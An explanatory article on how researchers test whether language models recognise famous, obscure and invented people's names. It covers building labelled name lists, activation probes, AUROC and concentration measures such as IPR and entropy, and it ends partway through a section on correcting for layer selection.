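# Do language models know which people they know? How recognition of famous, obscure and invented names is tested

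## What it means for a language model to recognise a name

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. During training it learns facts about many of the people mentioned in the text, but far more about some than others. Many web pages say when the basketball player LeBron James was born, for example, but a model can't learn when the basketball player Wilson Brown was born, because no such player exists. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses both names as examples in its study of Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, and Gemma declined to answer about Brown. There are no doubt real people called Wilson Brown, so the spelling of the name doesn't show that the player is invented.

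A model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, differ between any two prompts. Researchers want to know whether part of the difference is related to how much the model has learned about the person named. If it is, they call this recognition, or familiarity. The term means less than it would for a person: the model's internal state or its answer varies with whether it has learned about somebody, but the facts it has learned may still be wrong.

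Name recognition is of practical interest because language models sometimes invent biographies. They produce fluent text that is false or unsupported, which the field calls hallucination, and Ferrando and colleagues identify requests for information the model lacks as an important source of it. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, point out that people now often first encounter a stranger's name through a model's description. If the name is not in the model's weights, the model either answers "unknown" or makes up a biography. A model whose activations indicate that it has no information about a name could decline or search the web before answering. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested a simple version of this, in which a classifier estimates familiarity from the activations and blocks the answer when the estimate is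 low. It was competitive with other methods that act before the answer, but methods that inspect the finished answer predicted errors better on average. One likely reason is that a model can be familiar with a person and still get the facts wrong.

### Four separate questions

A language model learns about people only from text, so it can fail to recognise a real person and still recognise a fictional character. Only about one in eight of the 36 models that Li and Shi tested recognised gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Iron Man is fictional, but when Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) converted GPT-2's internal representation of his name into words in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" ranked near the top.

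Recognition research tries to find out whether a model has learned about a person. Nobody can check this by searching the weights for a name, so researchers use indirect measures. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma for several attributes of each entity, such as a player or a film, and called the entity known if the model got at least two right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the entities in between. They concede that some labels will be mistaken, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or know a player through facts that nobody asked about.

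A model that recognises a name may still get facts about the person wrong. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, on 42 famous Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. At every size, a classifier using the model's activations separated the famous athletes from the invented ones almost without error. Yet the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about only 19. The grading was strict, since all five sampled answers had to pass and an answer could fail just for hitting the length limit. Under a more lenient rubric, the counts ranged from 6 to 33. The usual error was to identify the athlete correctly but add false details, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

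A model may also decline to answer because it lacks the information. Ferrando and colleagues call this knowledge refusal, to distinguish it from declining for safety reasons. How often a model does this depends a good deal on how its developer trained it to behave in conversation. Google included examples of such refusals in Gemma 2's training. Brzezinka's audit of the Bielik models found only two refusals and one hedge in 2,520 answers, 1,680 of which were about obscure or invented athletes. A confident answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything about the person.

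### From a name to a fact

A language model reads a name as tokens, which are often fragments of words, so a name usually spans several of them. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, splits the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) counted two or more tokens in 87% of the names in their test set, with a median of three. Rare names usually break into more pieces, and the splits depend on the model. Bielik's two tokenizers split the same athletes' names into 2 to 8 and 4 to 11 tokens respectively.

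The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to the vector at each position. In the notation of Geva and colleagues, the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ is what attention adds, using information from other positions, and $m$ is what a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds. An MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. Because each layer adds to the vector, researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to predict the next token.

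In models of this kind, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. At "Piet" the model cannot yet use the rest of the name, and "nea" is the first token at which it can combine all four pieces. Many studies of recognition therefore examine the last token of a name.

To recognise a full name, a language model has to do more than add a score for the first name to a score for the surname. Researchers at Google DeepMind illustrate this with two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. If the model only added scores, the total for the two players would equal the total for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", so if both real players scored above some threshold, at least one of the recombined names would too. To pick out only the players, the network needs a step that responds to the combination. In the model the team studied, attention in the first two layers carried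 the first name over to the surname, and five MLP layers then turned the pair into the athlete's sport, with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. The team mostly failed to work out how those layers did this, but it found that MLP outputs were larger for known names than for unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames, even in one of the earliest layers.

What happens next is better understood, at least for facts that the model gets right. Geva and colleagues took about 1,200 such sentences for each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and disabled parts of the computation to see what broke. They describe three steps:

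1. Early MLP layers load the last token of the name with associated material. For the quarterback Joe Montana this included "NFL", "retired" and "quarterback". Switching off the early MLPs in GPT-2 removed about 88% of the material.
2. Information about what the prompt is asking reaches the final position.
3. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, fetch a matching attribute from the name and bring it to the final position. Blocking this route in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

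Models retrieve facts about a name less selectively than the list suggests. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found attention heads that extract the same attribute whatever the question is. For Michael Jordan, they extract "basketball" even when the prompt asks about his country. The vector at a name's last token also doesn't carry a complete copy of the name. When Morand and colleagues tried to regenerate names from that vector alone in the model Phi-2, they got an exact match in 64% of cases, against 93% when the model also had access to the text.

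*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) checked this more recently by swapping activations between pairs of prompts in four newer models, for example between one about the capital of France and one about the capital of Japan. In the early layers, swapping the vector at the country's name changed the answer to the other capital in 90 to 100% of cases, while swapping the vector at the end of the prompt did so in about 2.4%. In the late layers, the pattern reversed. The tests used items such as countries, verbs and chemical elements rather than people, but the route matches the one Geva and colleagues traced.

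This account describes successful recall. The model has no facts about Wilson Brown to retrieve, and Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that retrieve facts in Gemma attended less to unknown names than to known ones.

### Where and how researchers take a reading

Most measurements use one of two positions, which Brzezinka calls the entity point (the last token of the name) and the prompt point (the last token of the whole prompt). In the question about LeBron James, the entity point is the end of "James" and the prompt point is the question mark, or the formatting tokens that a chat model adds after it. The entity point is the first position where the model has read the whole name, and it gave Brzezinka slightly better separation. But an odd string of rare tokens could produce unusual activations there by itself, whatever the model has learned, so Brzezinka treats the prompt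 point, several tokens later, as the more cautious choice.

An activation probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations. Brzezinka's probe takes the residual-stream vector $h$ at one layer and computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot h + b$, with the weights chosen so that famous names score low and invented ones high. The probe is trained on four fifths of the names and scores the rest, in rotation, so that every name is scored by a probe that was not trained on it.

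A question probe is a fixed question with a rule for scoring the answer, and it needs no access to the model's activations. Li and Shi ask a model to tell what it knows about a named person, add a few words on the person's role and field to rule out namesakes, and invite the reply "unknown". A second model judges the answer and gives credit only for a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess or derive from the question. Invented people score 0.02 or less under the same procedure, on a scale from 0 to 1. This strict rule combines two of the four questions, since a model gets no credit for finding a name familiar unless it can also produce a true fact about the person. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player, yes or no. It tended to answer yes even for entities it knew nothing about. Two question probes can therefore give opposite results for the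 same name, so a result is hard to interpret without the wording and the scoring rule.

The usual summary of numerical scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. Suppose three famous names score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for familiarity, and two invented names score 0.5 and 0.1. The famous name scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The Google DeepMind team found a single neuron that tended to be more active on baseball players than on other athletes, with an AUROC of 0.893. If one baseball player and one other athlete are picked at random, the neuron is more active on the baseball player about 89 times in 100. The AUROC measures only ranking, not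 the score at which a model should start declining to answer or how many real people it would then decline to answer about.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe that scores 1.0 shows that the activations contain something that separates the two groups of names, but not that the model uses it. The probe is separate from the model and is trained to find any difference between the groups. Belinkov (2021) warned in *Probing Classifiers* that what a successful probe shows is less obvious than its users tend to assume, and recent reviews such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still make this point.

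A language model can use a piece of information for one task but not for another. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) had the model Qwen3-32B read descriptions of several characters in a row and trained probes to recover each character's traits. From the tokens that describe Bob, a probe could still recover the trait of Alice, who came just before him. The model used this second copy to work out who followed Alice in the story. For a plain question, such as whether anyone in the story is tall, it used Alice's own tokens instead, although the second copy also held the answer.

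A model's activations could distinguish known names from invented ones without affecting how it answers. This seems to happen in the Bielik models. Their activations separate famous athletes from invented ones nearly perfectly, but the models answer questions about both with the same confidence, and the difference the probe detects hardly ever leads to a refusal. To show that a model uses such a signal, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too. Ferrando and colleagues did this with Gemma. When they pushed its activations in a direction typical of known names, the model stopped declining to answer about Wilson Brown and made up an answer.

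## How lists of famous, obscure and invented names are built

Experiments on recognition start from a list of labelled names. A classifier trained on the list can pick up any difference between the groups, including one the researcher introduced by accident, so the results depend heavily on where the labels came from. A researcher can decide in advance who is famous, sort names by how well the model answers questions about them, count how many people look them up, or alter real names to make new ones. These methods can label the same person differently. Robert Lewandowski is famous by any ordinary standard, but the smallest Bielik model failed the strict grading on all 42 famous athletes, including him, so a list that counted only fully correct answers would put him in the unknown group.

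### Labels decided in advance

Brzezinka chose the groups before running any model. The Polish test set covers athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each domain, for a total of 504 names. The famous group includes the ski jumper Adam Małysz, the city of Warsaw, the poet Adam Mickiewicz and the composer Fryderyk Chopin. The obscure group consists of lower-league athletes, small villages, and minor authors and performers.

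The invented names had to look Polish. Brzezinka's example is "Roman Lewandowicz", which has an ordinary first name and a surname that follows Polish word formation. If the invented names were random strings of letters, a classifier could separate them from real ones by spelling alone, so the experiment would not test recognition. Brzezinka also tried to match the invented names in length to the famous ones, because a name that breaks into more tokens may produce different activations for that reason alone. The matching worked well for writers and musicians and less well for athletes. It was impossible for a few major cities, because the smaller models' tokenizer has a single token for the whole name, while an invented place name always takes several.

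Brzezinka asked "Who is …?" about people and "What is …?" about cities, so any comparison between people and cities also compares two wordings. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of category, Brzezinka ran the cities and the writers again with "What do you know about …?", which is grammatical in Polish for both.

In a set like this, "famous" means that Brzezinka presumed the models had read about the person many times, and "obscure" means that they almost certainly could not describe the person. These labels don't depend on a model's answers or on how somebody graded them, and every model gets the same list. But the presumption can be wrong for a particular model, and the labels would not show the error.

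### Labels from testing the model

Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma's answers to sort the names. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia, along with the attributes listed for each. They then prompted Gemma to supply each attribute and compared its answer with the database by fuzzy string matching, which also accepts answers that differ slightly from the recorded text.

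The study's main text counts an entity as known if it has at least two correct attributes, while an appendix sets the threshold, $\tau$, to 1. These agree if "known" means more than $\tau$ correct attributes. An entity with no correct attributes is unknown, so the rule discards only entities with exactly one.

A model can pass this test by luck. Suppose it knows nothing about an entity but guesses each of $n$ attributes correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it gets at least two right, and so earns the label "known", is

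$$1 - (1-p)^n - np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The last column of the table gives this chance for $p = 0.2$, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Type | Entities | Attributes | Labelled known by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams | 10% |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast | 34% |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates | 18% |
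| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, publication year, genre | 18% |

The same rule is therefore more lenient for films than for players, because a model gets six chances to guess about a film and only three about a player. Some attributes are also much easier to guess than others. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found that older models answered questions about an entity's country well regardless of how well known the entity was, probably because the name often indicates the country. The models also tended to fall back on the most common answer, such as red when asked for a colour. A model could use either shortcut to guess a city's country or a film's genre, but an exact birth date is hard to guess.

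The opposite error occurs when a model has learned about somebody but gets all the tested attributes wrong. Its training data might include dozens of match reports about a basketball player that never mention his birthplace. If the model has a 30% chance of recalling each of a player's three attributes, it will miss all three about 34% of the time, and the player will count as unknown. With six attributes, as for films, it will miss them all only 12% of the time. So if the rates were equal for players and films, players would more often be wrongly classed as unknown, and films would more often be wrongly classed as known.

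Ferrando and colleagues accept such errors because they wanted a reasonable separation, not a perfect classification. That is a fair defence for most of their purposes. Random errors mix the two groups and make a signal look weaker than it is, but errors that depend on how a name is spelled are a bigger problem. If models do better on cities whose names reveal the country, the known group will contain more such names, and a classifier could learn to detect those names instead of familiarity.

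All of the unknown entities in this set come from Wikidata and are real, so "unknown" here is closer to obscure than to invented. The method can't label an invented player, because he has no correct birth date to check the answer against. The labels are also specific to each model. A player may be unknown to the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 but known to the 9-billion-parameter version, so researchers who compare the two may be using different lists of people.

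### Labels from page views

The questions that Mallen and colleagues asked came mostly from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 that they built in 2022 and that later studies have often used as a source of popularity labels. Existing question sets leaned heavily towards well-known subjects, and the team wanted the full range. They proceeded as follows:

1. They drew facts at random from Wikidata for 16 types of relation, such as occupation, author, director and country. Each fact links a subject to an object, for example a film to its director.
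2. They inserted the subject into a question template written for that relation.
3. They accepted as correct every object that Wikidata lists for that subject and relation.
4. They looked up the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views and used them as its popularity.

The team used page views as a substitute for how often each subject appears in text on the web. Counting those appearances directly would mean matching names in billions of words of training text to the right people, which is expensive and prone to error, and the developers of models such as GPT-3 had not released the text. Another question set, EntityQuestions, uses the number of Wikipedia links instead of page views.

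Because a few subjects attract enormous numbers of readers, researchers usually take the logarithm of page views and group subjects into bins. Mallen and colleagues found that larger models did better mainly on subjects with more than $10^4$ views, while accuracy on less popular subjects hardly changed. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo 6B, GPT-Neo 20B and GPT-3 answered 15%, 16% and 19% correctly. These models are old, but the results show that a popularity label doesn't establish whether a model knows a subject. Some of the correct answers were surely guesses, but others may have reflected real knowledge of people a researcher would have labelled obscure.

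Across individual questions, a subject's log page views correlated only modestly with a correct answer, at about 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model and about 0.4 for GPT-3. Mallen and colleagues concluded that as models get larger, they reliably learn facts about less popular subjects. A popularity cut-off that separated known from unknown subjects in 2022 may therefore be too high for a newer model.

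PopQA lists page views for the answer as well as the subject, and studies use the two numbers differently. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) sorts questions by the average of the two. If an obscure sculptor with 200 views was born in a city with 1,000,000, the average is 500,100, so a question about the sculptor's birthplace would count as popular. Averaging may suit a study of question difficulty, but a study of whether models recognise the sculptor needs the sculptor's own count.

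Page views measure how famous or obscure a person is, but invented people have no pages. Researchers have to make up names to get a comparison group that models cannot have learned about.

### Labels from altered names

Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, started from real names and changed a few letters. Their dataset tests whether text-to-image models, which draw a picture from a written description, have learned a person's face, without needing a photograph of the person for comparison. The same way of building the list would also work for testing language models.

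The team began with 189,697 English Wikipedia pages about people, each with at least ten page views in a count dated 1 January 2026. They sampled evenly across bins of log page views, because most people on Wikipedia get a middling number of views and a random draw would have contained few stars. This yielded about 2,000 people, of whom the team kept the 1,269 who had a freely licensed photograph with a detectable face. Their page views range from roughly 100,000 for Shakira to about ten for Remo Ruffini.

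The team then split all the names in the original pool into parts and replaced each part of a chosen name with the most similar, but not identical, part from the pool that begins with the same letter. They measured similarity by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into the other. Jodie Foster became "Jolie Fuster", with one substitution in each part, and Katie Holmes became "Kathie Holes", with an insertion in the first name and a deletion in the surname. Every replacement comes from somebody's real name, so the results are more natural than random misspellings would be.

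To test a name, Alper and colleagues had a model draw four pictures of the person and passed the faces through a face-recognition network. They measured how much the four faces differed from one another, and how closely their average resembled the average face for some other name. An unfamiliar name tends to produce four different, rather generic people. A simple classifier used both measures to separate real names from altered ones, with these AUROC values:

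| Image model | All names | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.859 | 0.947 | 0.760 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.772 | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.781 | 0.888 | 0.639 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.785 | 0.844 | 0.681 |

In the least famous tenth of the list, the AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.56, about what guessing would give. This helps to rule out odd spelling in the altered names as the explanation for the other results, because the classifier should have been able to detect it for obscure people as well as famous ones. The pattern suggests that the classifier was responding to what the models had learned about the famous people.

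An altered name may also stay too close to the original. "Hassan Minhai" could easily be a misspelling of the comedian Hasan Minhaj, and an image model that treats it as one might draw him. To check for this, Alper and colleagues used SDXL-Base to compare the altered names with 100 random combinations of first names and surnames. The faces drawn for the altered names varied slightly more than those for the random combinations, but they should have varied less if the names still called up celebrities. This suggests that the altered names were different enough for one image model, but a language model is trained on a lot of misspelt text and may be better at identifying the intended person. Ferrando and colleagues' only evidence on this point is one example, "Michael Joordan", which activated a feature for unknown entities in Gemma.

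Changing a letter can also change what a name suggests about a person. When Paul Whitehouse becomes "Paulo Whithouse", the first name changes from English to Portuguese. Alper and colleagues did not control for such changes, and they mention them as a possible reason their results differ between demographic groups.

### Names too recent for the model to have learned

A model cannot have learned about somebody who first appeared in print after its training text was collected. A list of such people would contain only real names with natural spelling, so it would be a useful check on the other methods. Ferrando and colleagues applied the same idea to 283 song titles released after August 2024, the date they give as the models' knowledge cutoff. As they expected, features for unknown entities were active more often on these titles, and features for known entities less often.

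The weakness of this method is that a new song or person can have a name that is already in the training data. Songwriters reuse titles and everyday phrases, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the titles may overlap with the training data. People are even harder to use, because someone who becomes a head of government this year was probably a minister or a local councillor before, and an athlete's first championship comes after years of junior results. A researcher would have to show that hardly any text about the person existed before the cutoff, not just that the person became famous later. Such a list also goes out of date. Models trained in 2026 could have been trained on text about songs from late 2024, so a label that was right for Gemma 2 can be wrong for its successors.

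### Invented names that belong to somebody

Almost any natural-sounding name belongs to someone. Wilson Brown is an invented basketball player, but an American admiral of that name commanded an aircraft-carrier force in 1942. A model asked about "the player Wilson Brown" may have learned about the admiral. Recombining common first names and surnames, as the Google DeepMind team did with athletes, makes such coincidences more likely.

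Brzezinka screened the 168 invented Polish names with an automatic filter that removed unsuitable candidates, followed by manual checks for word form, confusion with well-known names, and notable bearers. Brzezinka also looked up every city, writer and musician name in a search engine and logged the replacements, but doesn't report doing so for the athletes. Alper and colleagues compared their altered names with the roughly 190,000 names in their pool and found no matches. But the pool covers only people whose pages use one general template, and English Wikipedia has separate templates for most footballers and politicians, so the comparison could have missed matches with them.

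If an invented name happens to belong to a real person, how much that matters depends on who the person is. Brzezinka argues that models won't have learned about a private individual who has the name. This argument is convincing for comparisons between famous and invented names, but less so for comparisons between obscure and invented names, because each match puts an obscure name in the invented group.

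Lists written by a language model need the same screening. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate their features with model-written fantasy sentences, which mix apparently new names such as "King Zephyrion" and "Khalindor" with the Philosopher's Stone and the Jabberwock. The last two are well known from alchemy and Lewis Carroll, so a model may well recognise them. The study uses these sentences only as examples, but a test set that labelled those two names as invented would be wrong.

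Real names can have more than one bearer too. Alper and colleagues note that a basketball player and a well-known machine-learning researcher are both called Michael Jordan, and that their dataset does not deal with such cases. They left out pages whose titles need a label in brackets, such as "John Smith (actor)", which removes many shared names. But the most famous bearer of a name usually has a page without a label, so this filter alone would not remove that person. Li and Shi instead add the person's role and field to the question.

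### Fame limited to one country or language

Brzezinka chose names that would be famous to a Polish model, then ran the same list on two sizes of Gemma 4, a newer Google model family without a Polish focus. Classifiers still separated famous cities and writers from invented ones well, but did noticeably worse on athletes and musicians, whose fame is more often confined to Poland. Brzezinka concludes that the signal depends on what a model has learned, not on what the dataset's maker considers famous.

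Part of the argument for this is weak. Brzezinka cites the low accuracy of the two Gemma models, which gave fully correct answers about only 3 and 7 of the 42 famous athletes. But the smallest Bielik model was even less accurate, and its activations still separated famous from invented athletes, so low accuracy doesn't show that the names are unfamiliar to a model. The difference between domains is better evidence, and so are the larger Gemma model's refusals. It declined to answer all five times it was asked about each of 7 supposedly famous athletes.

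English Wikipedia has a similar bias, so its page views do too. Ruffini, the Italian businessman who made Moncler an international fashion company, is at the bottom of the scale in *NAMESAKES*, although the Italian and financial press have written about him for years. The dataset is also unbalanced. The team estimates that 938 of its 1,269 people are White and 757 are men. Such a list may include few famous names from some parts of the world, so a classifier trained on it could learn to treat an unfamiliar style of name as a sign of an unfamiliar person.

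### Building a small set of people

The number of names a test needs depends on its purpose. *localising recognition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a search for recognition neurons that began with five known entities. Five can be enough to find candidate neurons, which the post then checks by using them to extract a much longer list of entities from the model. Measuring how well two groups separate takes more names. Even with 42 names in each group, Brzezinka advises against interpreting differences between models of less than about 0.05 in AUROC. To test whether an English-language model recognises basketball players, fifty players per group would be a reasonable start.

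All 150 names go into the same question, "When was the basketball player … born?" The words "basketball player" come before the name, so the model has already processed them when it reaches the name's last token. This reduces confusion with namesakes but does not eliminate it.

For the famous group, the researcher takes players from the highest page-view bin whose careers began at least ten years before the model's cutoff, and checks their page views in several languages. For the obscure group, they draw players at random from the lowest bins, within the same league and decades, because choosing by hand would favour players whose names merely look obscure. Each real player also needs a birth date, a birthplace and at least one team in Wikidata, so that the researcher can check the model's answers.

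The quickest way to invent players is to recombine or misspell the famous names, but this produces poor candidates. The table shows how the researcher might judge some of them, along with a few real players.

| Candidate | Intended group | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | Famous | Keep | Many readers in many languages, and no other prominent bearer |
| Michael Jordan | Famous | Drop | A prominent researcher has the same name |
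| A one-season player from the 1990s with few page views | Obscure | Keep | Real, little-known, and with answers to check |
| A similar player who became a star in another country | Obscure | Drop | English page views understate his fame |
| Tim James | Invented | Drop | Combines Tim Duncan and LeBron James, but a real Tim James played in the NBA |
| LeBron Duncan | Invented | Drop | The first name alone points strongly to LeBron James |
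| Tim Dumcan | Invented | Drop | The model may read it as a misspelling |
| Wilson Brown | Invented | Drop | The name of an American admiral |

A better way to invent names is to pair the first names of some obscure players with the surnames of others, which keeps the parts of the names about equally common in both groups. The invented names must also match the obscure and famous ones in number of tokens, as counted with the tested model's tokenizer. The researcher searches for each remaining name in Wikidata, in lists of professional and college players and on the web, and replaces any that belongs to a basketball player or another person with a public profile. The researcher logs the replacements so that others can see which names failed and why.

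Finally, the researcher asks the model for the birth date, birthplace and teams of each of the 100 real players and gives each player a second label. A player is known if the model gets two or three of these right, undecided if it gets one, and unknown if it gets none. Some famous players will turn out to be unknown and some obscure ones known. The researcher should decide how to handle these players before looking at any activations, to avoid the temptation to remove names that spoil the result. One sensible choice is to run the main comparison on the original groups, then repeat it without the players whose two labels conflict. If only the second comparison shows a clear separation, the signal probably depends more on what the model can recall about a player than on how famous he is.

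## Reading recognition from a model's activations

The obvious way to find out how much a model has learned about somebody is to ask it questions and check the answers. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to predict the result of such a quiz from the name alone. They gave each model the prompt "This document describes" followed by a name, and took the activations at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the network. They rescaled the activations to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged the three layers into one vector $z$. They then trained a probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities) to compute

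$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of weights and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The training target was the share of questions about the subject that the model answered correctly. Pythia 12B answered 67% of its questions about George Washington correctly, so the target for that pair was 0.67.

Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 subjects from PopQA and kept a fifth for the final test. Across six models, KEEN's predictions correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. Even 0.68 accounts for less than half of the variation between subjects, so KEEN gives only a rough estimate. It also doesn't show which facts a model is missing. But a probe trained on quiz results also worked on a different task, where its scores correlated at about 0.6 with the share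 of true claims in biographies that the models wrote.

A retraining experiment suggests that KEEN scores depend on what a model has learned, not just on how a name is spelled. Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, the model's accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 and the subject's KEEN score rose by 0.18, although the name was the same.

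The retraining also made the model worse at answering questions about other subjects, and KEEN scores mostly did not reflect this. For 85 of those subjects, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average KEEN score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. When the team copied the subject's vectors from a middle layer to a point near the end of the network, skipping most of the retrained upper layers, accuracy returned almost to its old level. The information was still in the activations, but the upper layers no longer turned it into answers.

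### Training a probe on two groups of names

KEEN predicts a number for each subject. To test recognition more directly, researchers train a probe to separate two groups, such as famous and invented names:

1. They put every name into the same question and run the model on each prompt once, without generating an answer.
2. At each layer, they save the residual-stream vector at the entity point or the prompt point.
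3. For each layer, they fit a logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum that best separates the two groups.
4. They score each name with a probe that was not trained on it, and calculate the AUROC from these scores.

The third step looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for name $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for an invented name and −1 for a famous one. The first term shrinks as more names fall clearly on the correct side. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. This penalty is what makes the regression "regularised".

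The penalty and the fourth step matter because the vectors are so long. Each vector in the Bielik models has between 1,536 and 4,096 numbers, but a comparison of famous and invented athletes has only 84 names. With more dimensions than names, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even groups chosen at random, so a perfect score on the training names is not evidence of recognition.

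Most researchers use a weighted sum, called a linear probe, rather than a small neural network. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which trains probes to detect unsupported answers, gives the usual reason, which is that a probe with several layers can compute the target itself instead of only recovering what the activations already encode linearly. A linear probe also needs very little compute. Even if the activations are rescaled first, the calculation reduces to one weighted sum, which takes under half a millisecond in that study.

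### Famous and invented names in the Bielik models

Brzezinka trained probes of this kind on four Bielik models with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters, reading the activations at the prompt point. The 7-billion-parameter model is a compressed version of a larger one, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. At every size and in all four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), the best layer's AUROC for famous against invented names was between 0.99 and 1.00. With 42 names in each group there are 1,764 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.99 means the probe ranked about 18 of them the wrong way round.

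Signals from the models' output separated the athletes less well. Brzezinka measured how uncertain each model was about the first token of its answer, which gave an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.83. Another signal, semantic entropy, measures how much several answers to the same question differ in meaning. With five answers per name, it scored 0.71 to 0.83 but required five times as many model runs. Five is a small sample for this method, so more answers might have improved its score.

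### Measures that need no training

Brzezinka also tested whether a simpler property of the activations, how concentrated they are, could reveal recognition. The idea is based on an analogy with physics, where a wave in a disordered material can be confined to one spot or spread throughout it. Recalling a known person might strongly activate a few neurons, while making something up might weakly activate many.

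To measure this, Brzezinka took the activations $a_i$ of the neurons inside one MLP layer and converted them into shares of the total squared activation:

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

Two standard formulas then summarise the shares, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy $S$:

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2 \qquad\qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Suppose a layer has four neurons, with activations (3, 1, 1, 1). The squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the shares are 0.75 for the first neuron and about 0.083 for each of the others. The IPR is $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.083^2$, or about 0.58. Its reciprocal, 1.7, is the effective number of active neurons. If the activations are (1, 1, 1, 1) instead, each share is 0.25, the IPR is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.84 in the first case and 1.39 in the second, so concentrated activity has a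 high IPR and a low entropy.

For athletes, the better of the two measures, entropy and IPR, separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98, depending on the model. Across all four domains, the range was 0.95 to 1.00. Entropy did as well as IPR or better in the three smaller models, but in the largest it scored 0.90 and IPR scored 0.97.

Brzezinka reports whichever is larger, the AUROC or one minus the AUROC. A score of 0.95 therefore shows that a measure separates the groups, but not which group has the more concentrated activations. Brzezinka proposes sending prompts with widely spread activations to a search tool. This assumes that unfamiliar names produce the wider spread. Calculating IPR or entropy doesn't require labels, but choosing the layer and the measure does, so a practical version would need at least a small labelled list.

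The results also depend on how the researcher treats extreme activations. Some neurons in language models have very large activations for almost any input, and squaring the activations makes these neurons dominate the shares. Brzezinka therefore clipped each layer's activations at their 99th percentile, and checked three alternatives on the smallest model with a slightly shorter list of athletes. The best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 for IPR and from 0.89 to 0.94 for entropy, and the 99th percentile gave the highest score for both.

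Individual layers were much less stable. Layer 22, the best layer for entropy in the main experiment, scored 0.95 there but 0.51 with clipping at the 95th percentile, which is no better than guessing. At every setting, at least one layer separated the groups well, but a layer chosen at one setting may not work at another.

### Correcting for the choice of layer

All these figures come from the best layer, and choosing the best of many scores inflates the result. The smallest Bielik model has 32 layers and Brzezinka tried two concentration measures on each, which makes 64 scores to choose from. If the labels were random, each score would differ from 0.5 by chance. For two groups of 42, the standard deviation of the AUROC for one fixed measure at one layer would be

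$$\sqrt{\frac{42 + 42 + 1}{12 \times 42 \times 42}} \approx 0.063$$

A single score would then reach 0.62 in one direction or the other about one time in 20. If the 64 scores were independent, at least one would do so about 96% of the time. But neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the scores are not independent, and the true figure has to come from simulation.

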